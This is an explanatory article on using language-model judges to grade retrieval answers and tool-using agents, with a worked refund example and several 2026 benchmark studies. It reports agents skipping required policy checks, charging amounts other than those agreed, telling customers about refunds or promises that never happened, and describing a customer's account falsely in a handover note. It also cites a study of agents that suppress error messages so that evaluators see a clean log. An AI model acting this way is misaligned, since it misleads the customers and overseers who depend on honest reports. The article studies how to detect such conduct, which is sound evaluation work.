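# Using language-model judges to evaluate tool-using agents from their recorded tool calls

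## Background: how a language model judges an answer drawn from retrieved documents

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It is an alternative to human graders, who are slow and expensive, and to older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text and do badly on questions with many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of such judges. In it, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

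Researchers soon used language-model judges to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents that a search step has fetched. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant what it costs to return a pair of opened headphones. The system searches the shop's help pages and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for evaluating such systems, gives two reasons for retrieving documents. A model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that are rare in the training text. Both problems apply to a shop's current return policy.

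### The judge as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item judged, C is the context that the developer supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict: a score, a preference between two candidates, or a written critique. Many prompts ask for reasons along with the score. For the headphones question, x is the assistant's answer, and C holds the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the grading instructions. The context is fixed, in that the developer assembles it beforehand and the judge has no means of looking anything up. (Some newer judges do gather evidence of their own.)

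A judge can grade one answer or compare two. Zheng and colleagues note that single grades can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes, while the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. The contents of the judge's prompt can also make a large difference. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct 14 times with the default prompt, and 3 times when the prompt included a reference solution. In at least one of the failures, the wrong answer in the prompt misled GPT-4 on a problem it could solve when asked separately. In RAG, the retrieved passages partly serve as a reference solution, and nobody has to write them for the purpose.

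### The three checks

Es and colleagues split the grading of a RAG answer into three checks, none of which needs a human-written model answer.

The first check is whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question. The judge copies, word for word, the sentences that could help to answer it. The score is the number of those sentences divided by the number of sentences retrieved, so if four sentences out of ten bear on the restocking fee, the score is 0.4. A low score points to a fault in the search step, which runs before the answering model writes anything. Irrelevant text costs money to process, and models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long prompt.

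Next comes support, which *Ragas* calls faithfulness and other authors call groundedness. It takes two prompts. One breaks the answer into short, separate claims. The other presents the claims together with the passages, and asks for a brief explanation and then a yes or no on whether the passages support each claim. The score is

support = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the retrieved passage reads, "Opened items carry a 10% restocking fee, which we deduct from the refund." The assistant answers that the fee is 10%, that the shop takes it out of the refund, and that members do not pay it. The passage supports the first two of these three claims but doesn't mention members, so the score is 2/3, or about 0.67.

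The third claim might still be true, because support measures only whether the passages back up an answer's claims. An answer that accurately repeats an out-of-date help page would score a perfect 1. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, although a customer who is a member may act on the unsupported one.

The last check is whether the answer addresses the question. *Ragas* gives a model only the answer and has it write several questions the answer could be responding to. A second model turns these questions and the original into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The score is the average similarity between the generated questions and the original, and it does not measure whether the answer is true. If the original question were about fees, an accurate paragraph about delivery times would score low because the generated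 questions would be about delivery.

LangChain, a maker of software for building language-model applications, lists a similar set of checks (document relevance, faithfulness, helpfulness) and recommends language-model judges for RAG because they can score the consistency between texts. The method works mainly for that reason, since the question, the evidence and the answer are all text and fit into one prompt. The answer also changes nothing in the world, so there are no hidden effects for the judge to miss. When the assistant tells the customer about the fee, the shop's records stay the same.

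### How well judges agree with people

Es and colleagues tried their checks on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, where annotators had picked the better of two answers or of two sets of passages. The checks made the same pick in 95% of cases for support, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for passage relevance. The support figure probably flatters the method, because ChatGPT had written one answer of each pair with the page in front of it and the other without. Still, simply asking ChatGPT for a support score from 0 to 10 reached only 72%, so splitting the answer into claims seems to have helped. (Some of that gap may come from tied scores, which they broke at random.)

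A much larger test came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the institute's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Both labelled whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. Their labels matched 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch, and 72% of the time on a separate group of questions where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first. Some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's label.

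GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors, often choosing "partial support" where the assessor had chosen "no support". It is less clear who was right. Another person relabelled 537 of the disputed cases and agreed with GPT-4o on about half and with the original assessor on about a third. Some assessors had missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

Averaging hides much of this disagreement. When Thakur and colleagues ranked whole systems by their average support scores, the human and GPT-4o rankings had a Kendall's τ correlation above 0.79, where 1 means identical orderings and around 0 means unrelated ones. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern a year later in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. Their open-weight judge, GPT-OSS 120B, agreed closely with humans on the ranking of systems but differed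 considerably on individual questions. A judge's scores can therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems and still be weak evidence about any one answer.

Newer judges do well when the error is definite. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered one fact in the source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had models answer from the altered text. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, ranged from 80% to 88%. These scores may be too low, because a person who reviewed 25 apparent false alarms found that none was actually a false alarm, and that in 22 of them the judge had caught a different, genuine error.

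*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that three recent judges matched human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims labelled supported or unsupported. Raw percentages like these need some care, since two graders who both pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each pass 80% of answers at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a standard set of human-rated chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.48. (The percentage leaves out the comparisons that people had called a tie.)

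Judges appear noticeably better at assessing whether retrieved text supports an answer than whether the answer is correct, as measured by kappa. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, the judge's kappa with two reviewers was about 0.6 to 0.7 on faithfulness, similar to the kappa between the reviewers, but close to zero on factual consistency. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a policy assistant for students, reports a kappa of 0.40 on groundedness and 0.14 on correctness. Its judge, GPT-5.4, had the same retrieved text as the assistant. A plausible explanation is that the prompt contains all the evidence needed to judge support but may lack facts needed to judge correctness.

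Judges also respond to things that should not matter. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in a pair, has faded in recent models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for judges of 2026, against 37 and 21 for two judges of 2024. Norman and colleagues still measured a strong position bias in some smaller, cheaper models. They found that length bias, a preference for the longer answer whatever its content, was tiny in all 21 judges they tested. Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges marked padded answers down.

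Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, seems more persistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge on one set of medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. But Selvam and Ghosh found almost no such effect on planted errors, where a judge caught mistakes in its own model's answers about as often as other judges did. Perhaps checking a claim against a passage depends less on taste. Judges make further errors when they evaluate agent runs.

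### From an answer to a run

An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop. In LangChain's description, the model either selects a tool or writes a reply. If it selects a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the output to the model as a message, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model selects no tool.

A tool call is a request made up of the tool's name and its arguments (the values the tool needs, such as an order number). The tool result is whatever comes back, including an error message. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one run, including the final reply to the user.

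Suppose the shop now replaces its question-answering assistant with an agent that can handle returns. The same customer writes in to send back the headphones, a 120-dollar order, and asks for a refund. The agent must follow the shop's policy, meaning the written rules for its task. These require it to check that the order is eligible before it refunds anything, and to deduct the 10% restocking fee. The fee comes to 12 dollars, so the right refund is exactly 108 dollars. A correct run makes five tool calls:

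| Step | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` | The customer's account |
| 2 | `lookup_order` | One pair of headphones, 120 dollars |
| 3 | `get_policy` | Check eligibility first; deduct a 10% restocking fee |
| 4 | `check_eligibility` | The order is eligible for return |
| 5 | `issue_refund(108)` | Refund of 108 dollars completed |

The agent then replies that it has refunded 108 dollars, the price less the 12-dollar fee. The third call resembles the retrieval step in RAG because it fetches text for the model to use. The first four calls only look things up, while the fifth moves the shop's money.

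## What changes when the thing judged is an agent's run

A judge of RAG answers checks one text against passages that a search step has selected. The returns agent's run is harder to judge because the agent selects its own evidence, changes the shop's records, and can reach the right refund in more than one way.

### Evidence, actions and the end state

In RAG, the search step runs before every answer, so a judge can assume the model was given some evidence. The returns agent, however, can call `issue_refund(108)` without first calling `check_eligibility`. If it skips the check and the order happens to be eligible, the customer gets the right refund, but the agent had no grounds for issuing it.

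Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, also require the evidence to concern the exact thing the agent acts on. If the customer has two 120-dollar orders, looking up one does not establish the price of the other, even though the prices match. Their benchmark uses a program rather than a judge model to check whether the agent had the required evidence before each action. Claude Opus 5 was right in 97.7% of cases when it only had to say whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. It succeeded in 60.3% of a different set of cases, where it had to investigate and then carry out one action itself. Failures across the ten configurations they tested often began before the action, when agents stopped investigating too early or acted too soon.

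Some actions are also hard to take back. The shop can correct a wrong sentence about the restocking fee by sending another message, but a wrong refund has already left its account. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the party undoing the action can write that state back alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refund probably fails the last two, since the customer has the money and may have spent it. If the agent refunds 120 dollars and the shop later charges the customer 12, the charge compensates the shop but doesn't restore the earlier state.

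Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real tools by how far their effects can be reversed. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched them. In most of the other ratings, the action was harder to undo than in the draft.

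Because the agent acts, its success depends partly on the end state, the condition of the shop's systems when the run is over. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, "I have refunded 108 dollars" is a good reply only if the payment records show that refund on that order.

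Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used benchmark around the end state. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, the agent helps with the company's tools, and a program scores the run:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts. Each is 0 otherwise. For the headphones, the database would need to contain one $108 refund and no other change, and the program might look for "108" in the agent's messages.

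### Different routes, early errors and repeat runs

The returns agent could read the policy before it looks up the order, or afterwards. Both routes are fine, so a judge cannot simply compare the run with one model sequence of calls. Anthropic advises against tests that demand particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. It concludes that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path. In one case Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. (The airline might have seen this differently.)

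This is a good argument against penalising steps just because they are unusual. It is weaker where the policy fixes part of the path, as the shop's policy does by requiring the eligibility check before the refund. A test can enforce that ordering and leave the rest open. Lin and colleagues do roughly this by accepting any order in which each action comes after the evidence and earlier results it depends on.

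A mistake early in a run can also spoil what follows. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong order and finds a 200-dollar speaker. It checks that the speaker is eligible, deducts 10% and refunds 180 dollars. Each of these later steps is reasonable given the one before, so a judge that grades them separately could pass them all. *FALAT* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures to their source, also notes that later symptoms can obscure the original error.

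Later steps can also hide an early error by repairing it. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' calls one at a time to find the first that could not validly run, for instance because it used an out-of-date identifier. On one benchmark, a GPT-5.4 agent working from an unchecked plan completed 94% of its tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls, so at least 47% of its runs succeeded despite an invalid call. Such a call doesn't necessarily break any policy, but it could be costly in a system that moves money.

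An agent can also handle the same request differently from one run to the next, checking eligibility in one and skipping it in another. In Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), *Reason Less, Verify More*, an agent based on the small model gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of its runs on airline tasks, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 8.0% of the tasks.

### From one support check to four tests

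A judge has more to compare in an agent's run than an answer and its retrieved text. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading information, writing changes to a system, and communicating with the user. In the refund run, the first four tool calls are reads, `issue_refund` is a write, and the final reply is a communication.

Rₜ, Wₜ and Mₜ (for message) denote these at step t, and Aₜ denotes all three together. P is the policy and O≤ₜ is everything the tools have returned up to step t. The policy text counts as P even though the returns agent fetches it with a tool. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and ∀t means "at every step". The four tests, in slightly simplified notation, are as follows.

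**Policy compliance** is about what the agent does. Every action must obey the policy:

policy compliance = 1[∀t: Aₜ satisfies P]

The agent fails if it refunds 108 dollars without checking eligibility, or if it checks and then refunds the full 120. RAG evaluation has no real counterpart to this test.

**Policy faithfulness** is about what the agent tells the user about the rules. Every such claim must be in the policy:

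policy faithfulness = 1[∀t: policy claims in Mₜ ⊆ P]

Suppose the agent issues the refund correctly but then adds that members pay no restocking fee. The run fails because the shop's policy contains no such exemption.

**Execution consistency** compares the agent's account of its actions with the actions themselves:

execution consistency = 1[∀t: action claims in Mₜ ↔ (Rₜ, Wₜ)]

The agent fails if it tells the customer that it has issued the refund but never called `issue_refund`. The arrow points both ways, so it also fails if it makes the refund and doesn't mention it. (Taken literally, the formula compares a message only with the calls made at the same step. The sensible reading covers the whole run so far.)

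**Data faithfulness** is the closest to the support check in RAG. Any data the agent reports must come from a tool result it has already received:

data faithfulness = 1[∀t: data in Mₜ ⊆ O≤ₜ]

The agent fails if it tells the customer that the headphones cost 130 dollars when `lookup_order` returned a price of 120. It also fails if it guesses the right price before looking it up, because no tool result supports the claim yet.

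Unlike the support score in RAG, these tests give no partial credit, so a single false claim reduces the test's score to 0, whether it concerns the size of the refund or a trivial detail. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### Outcome against procedure

The end state and the four tests can disagree, which gives four possible results for the refund:

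| | Procedure followed, user told the truth | Procedure broken or user misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| **End state right** | Clean success: the agent checks eligibility, refunds 108 dollars and says so | Corrupt success: the agent refunds 108 dollars without checking eligibility |
| **End state wrong** | Open failure: `issue_refund` returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the refund did not go through | Includes most false successes: the agent never calls `issue_refund` but tells the customer that the money is on its way |

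A false success is a run in which the agent says the task is done but the end state shows it is not. It normally belongs in the bottom right cell, because the agent has misinformed the user. The exception is when a tool reports a refund as completed but the payment has failed. An agent that repeats this to the user has followed the procedure and reported what it saw, even though the customer has not received the money.

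A score based only on the end state is the same for both cells in the top row. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, they pointed out that an agent could get full marks for processing a return without the customer confirmation that the benchmark's policy requires.

Cao and colleagues found worse examples among the airline runs that got full marks. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed an ordinary membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member in its handover note to human staff. The database had not changed, so the run passed. In another, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's agreement, and charged $209.

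### Tools that execute forbidden calls

Whether a tool stops an agent that breaks the rules depends on how its developers built it. If `issue_refund` accepts any valid order number and any amount, it returns "completed" for a refund of 120 dollars just as it would for the correct 108. Reddy and colleagues call such a tool policy-permissive, because it checks the form of a call but relies on the agent to follow the policy. A self-enforcing version would return an error unless the order was eligible and the amount was 108 dollars.

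The same system can contain both kinds of check. In τ-bench, an agent that tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error. But the airline's booking tool relies on the agent to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

Permissive tools make violations easy to miss. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 78% of the gpt-4o-mini agent's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. A permissive refund tool would also allow corrupt successes, since it would refund an eligible order whether or not the agent had checked eligibility. A series of tool results reading "completed" is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the policy.

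Reddy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding small programs that checked certain calls against the policy before letting them run. The agent's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of their own rules, similar programs did not help (37 successes in 64 runs, compared with 40 without them). The problem also occurs in larger models. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the programs blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 airline runs, though some programs also blocked legitimate calls.

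### How common corrupt success is

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. They counted a success as clean only if it passed the four tests and two more, which checked whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. GPT-5 judged the runs from a prompt containing the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript.

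| Model and domain | Reported success | Clean success | Share of successes that were corrupt | Tasks passed cleanly in all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 3% |
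| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. The choice of measure also changes which model scores higher. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 has a higher reported success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% versus 61%) but a lower clean success rate (16% versus 27%).

Because a language model produced these labels, some of the corrupt successes might be the judge's own mistakes. Cao and colleagues therefore checked all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them, or about 95%: 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 60 of 63 for Mistral-Large-3. Removing the other seven would lower the airline rates by only a few percentage points.

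I̲n one respect the check was limited: it covered only runs that the judge had flagged.

The real rates could be higher if the judge missed violations in the runs it passed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as those of the other two models, and a check of flagged runs cannot show whether it judged its own too leniently.

The manual analysis also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket, which the policy forbids. GPT-5 rightly refused and offered a new booking for 186 dollars. The model playing the customer accepted but put the end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The run got full marks because the database was unchanged. If the agent had made this legitimate booking, it would have scored 0, because the task's author had not allowed for a new reservation.

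Mistral-Large-3 benefited from the same fault on the same task. It invented a flight and agreed to cancel the ticket in violation of the policy, but the conversation ended before it could do so. Some reported successes are therefore accidental. So are some reported violations, since the early ending, not the agent, caused 4 of the 14 Mistral-Large-3 cases counted under execution consistency.

Two other studies find high rates with different rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judges the run against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Many of these violations were minor. Across all 140 Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were for writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which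 the instructions forbid but may do the customer no harm. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself when it should have used the calculator tool. Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 flags of one type, and they found no false alarms, so the violations seem mostly real. The 83% is still not comparable with Cao and colleagues' figures, because a run can count towards it without misleading the user or taking a consequential forbidden action.

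*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used weightier rules, drawn largely from regulations in areas such as banking and insurance. For example, a bank that requires written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so and provide the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly but leave this out. Seven models made 840 runs. Of the 582 that reached the right outcome, 466 (80%) failed the procedural checks.

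A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the only grader to reject 329 of those 466 runs, so the result depends heavily on it. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95% of the judge's failing verdicts. The expert's verdicts work out to 93 failures, compared with the judge's 87, so the judge does not appear to have been too harsh overall. But Yu and colleagues had used these runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower.

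## Why the judge needs the tool calls as well as the final reply

Cao and colleagues gave their judge the full transcript of each run. A cheaper setup, carried over from RAG, gives the judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and the judge decides whether the agent handled the case well. A reply-only judge can catch some faults. If the agent tells the customer it will look into the matter and then stops, the reply itself shows that the work is unfinished.

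Other faults don't show in the reply. In the corrupt success from the refund example, the returns agent skips `check_eligibility` and then truthfully tells the customer that it has refunded 108 dollars. It could have sent the same reply if it had made the check.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, draws out the consequence, which needs two premises. The judge's verdict depends only on the request and the reply, and the fault changes neither. Write V(r) for what the judge sees of the faulty run r, and r₀ for the same run without the fault. Then

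if V(r) = V(r₀), then P(flag | r) = P(flag | r₀)

The judge may still give the two runs different verdicts if its model samples output at random, but it is no more likely to flag the faulty run than the clean one. A more capable model doesn't help, because it receives the same text for both runs.

The first premise fails if the judge can look things up itself. It could search the payment records and find a refund of 120 dollars instead of the correct 108, but it couldn't detect a missing eligibility check, because the records show 108 dollars whether or not the agent made the check. The second premise is strict, because real agents rarely word two replies identically. But differences in wording that are unrelated to the fault don't help the judge find it.

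*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example in which two runs of an agent answer a question about some code in the same words. In one run the agent searched the code and read the relevant file, and in the other it retrieved nothing and answered from memory. A judge that sees only the replies cannot tell the runs apart. Human evaluators can face a similar problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees an empty log after a software installation and cannot tell whether it went smoothly or the agent suppressed the error messages.

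The missing check matters even though the customer received the right refund, because an agent that skips it on an eligible order may well skip it on an ineligible one too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an evaluation should predict how an agent will behave in use, as well as record whether it succeeded once.

### Paired discrimination

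The usual way to test a judge is to plant faults in correct runs and measure recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags. Recall can mislead badly here, because a judge that flags many replies for no good reason will also flag many faulty ones. Mohammadi's remedy is to judge each faulty run and the clean run it came from separately, and compare the verdicts:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean one. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean versions flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.

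Suppose we have 50 correct runs that each refund 108 dollars, and a copy of each with the eligibility check removed. A reply-only judge tends to flag refunds that are smaller than the price, and it flags 30 of the 50 correct runs. The copies have the same replies, so it flags the same 30. Its recall is 60%, which looks like moderate skill, but it never flags one run in a pair without the other, so b₁₀, b₀₁ and Δ are all 0.

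Now suppose a trajectory judge, which sees the steps, flags 2 of the originals and 45 of the copies, including the copies of those 2. Then b₁₀ is 43, b₀₁ is 0, and Δ is 43/50, or 0.86.

### The support-desk experiment

Mohammadi tested this on a simulated support desk. Its tools include the five that the returns agent uses, and its refund tool is permissive. In some scenarios the customer is due a full refund, and in some a refund less a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent must pass the case to a person, for example because the return window has closed.

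A fixed script makes the correct calls in every case. To create a faulty run, a program edits the script's calls at one step and replays them, so the tool results come from the simulated desk. The labels are therefore exact, and nobody has to annotate the runs by hand. The test set had 400 runs, with 100 clean and 50 for each of six faults.

The two main judges both used Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model, and their prompts contained the same procedure and the same list of fault types. One saw only the request and the reply. The other saw every step, with instructions to check each against the procedure. Recall and paired discrimination came out as follows:

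| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge: recall (Δ) | Step-checking judge: recall (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the order up again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
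| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

On the first four faults, the reply-only judge's recall of 34% to 76% reflects no detection at all. In this round Mohammadi had verdicts on both runs for 151 of those 200 faults, and the judge's verdict, confidence and explanation were identical in every pair. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 and none of the 100 clean runs. (A hundred runs is a small sample, and its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.)

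The reply-only judge's recall differs between faults because of where the program could plant each one. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 in which the agent passed the case on. A skipped check or a wrong amount can only occur in a run with a refund, and those are the runs whose replies the judge flags most often. Overall, it flagged 33% of clean runs, even though its prompt told it not to treat the absence of the steps as evidence of a failure.

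The problem remains when the faults are sorted by whether they spoil the outcome. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or no resolution, and 45% of those that left the outcome intact. The 84% overstates how well it spots serious errors, because measured against the clean runs, the two figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05. All that remains comes from the two faults that change the reply.

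Mohammadi tested three other judges. The first was a set of hand-written rules. The second used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, to check each step. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, the highest of the five judges, but its paired discrimination was about −0.01. The third took a majority vote over three samples from the 14B step-checking judge. Voting tripled the running time and gave no measurable gain (0.81, compared with 0.83 for a single pass).

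Some of the planted faults were easier for the step-checking judge to catch because the program kept the original reply even when it changed the amount refunded. For an order like the headphones, it would remove the eligibility check and refund the full 120 dollars, while the reply still said 108. A judge that sees the steps can notice this mismatch, which affects 75 of the 200 faults. An ordinary agent would probably have stated the amount it refunded. However, the judge also flagged all 25 skipped checks on full-price refunds, where the amount was right and the missing call was the only sign of a fault.

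### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two 14B judges had different instructions and different inputs, so either difference could explain the gap. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations of instructions and input, after publishing his predictions. This time every fault had a verdict on its clean version.

| What the judge sees | What it is asked | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed | False alarms |
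|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

For faults that leave the reply unchanged, the steps are indispensable. Asking for a step-by-step check without showing the steps achieves nothing, as the argument predicts. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair on which the judge gave two different verdicts to the same prompt.)

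The judge's instructions also matter, though less. The judge that saw the steps but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason still reached 0.69. It flagged all 100 refunds made without the check or for the wrong amount, including the 25 where the reply contained nothing wrong. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy, and only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. These faults are in how the agent gathered its evidence, so a judge focused on the result could easily miss them.

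The rerun also showed how unstable recall can be. After Mohammadi updated the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the four unchanged-reply faults dropped from 34–76% to 20–26%, even though the prompt and model weights were the same. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

### Invented promises in the reply

The step-checking judge did badly on one fault that was visible in the reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly but ended its reply with one of four made-up statements, such as that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The judge caught 9 of the 50. Its paired discrimination was 0.18, hardly better than the reply-only judge's 0.16.

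Even that figure depends mostly on one sentence about a made-up 10-euro voucher, which the judge flagged all 8 times it appeared. It flagged the other three statements only once in 42 runs. In one case the reply added, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92.

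A keyword search found that 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for these misses discussed the reply, so the judge had not simply overlooked the replies. Eleven explanations mentioned the invented statement and accepted it. The prompt had also included the rule that the reply may assert only what the tool results support. Voting did not help much, because in 32 of the majority judge's 42 misses none of the three samples had flagged the run.

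So a judge that reads the steps still needs to check the reply separately. The obvious way is to adapt the support check from RAG, which tests whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and use the tool results in place of the passages. Mohammadi did not test this.

### Real agents and a second environment

Planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents actually make. When Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases itself, the rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge again had higher recall but many more false alarms. It flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 that had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of those that had passed.

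A trajectory judge may not be better at catching every type of fault. In the seven runs that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order, took no further action, and sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The sample is small, and the labelling rules cannot detect two of the six fault types, including invented promises.

The main experiment also covered just one support desk and two small models. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, has since applied the same paired measure to agents working with simulated health records. She took correct runs and planted one error in each copy, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, then assessed 416 faulty runs and the clean runs behind them. The averages below are for judges told to examine each step:

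| What the judge sees | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Tool results as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer again scored zero when the fault left the answer unchanged, as they had to under the argument. More surprisingly, they did no better when the fault changed the answer, which the argument doesn't require. This is probably because a wrong laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge with nothing to compare it to.

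The tool results also matter. When the judges saw the calls without the results, they still flagged 39% of correct runs. In the refund example, a judge would see that the agent called `check_eligibility` but not whether the order was eligible.

Even with the full run, judges had the most trouble detecting misreported values in the answer, with a paired discrimination of 0.45. Without the agent's reasoning, it was about 0.63, so the reasoning seems to have made the judges more likely to accept the answer. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty run. In nine of them, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. Mohammadi's judge accepted invented promises in a similar way.

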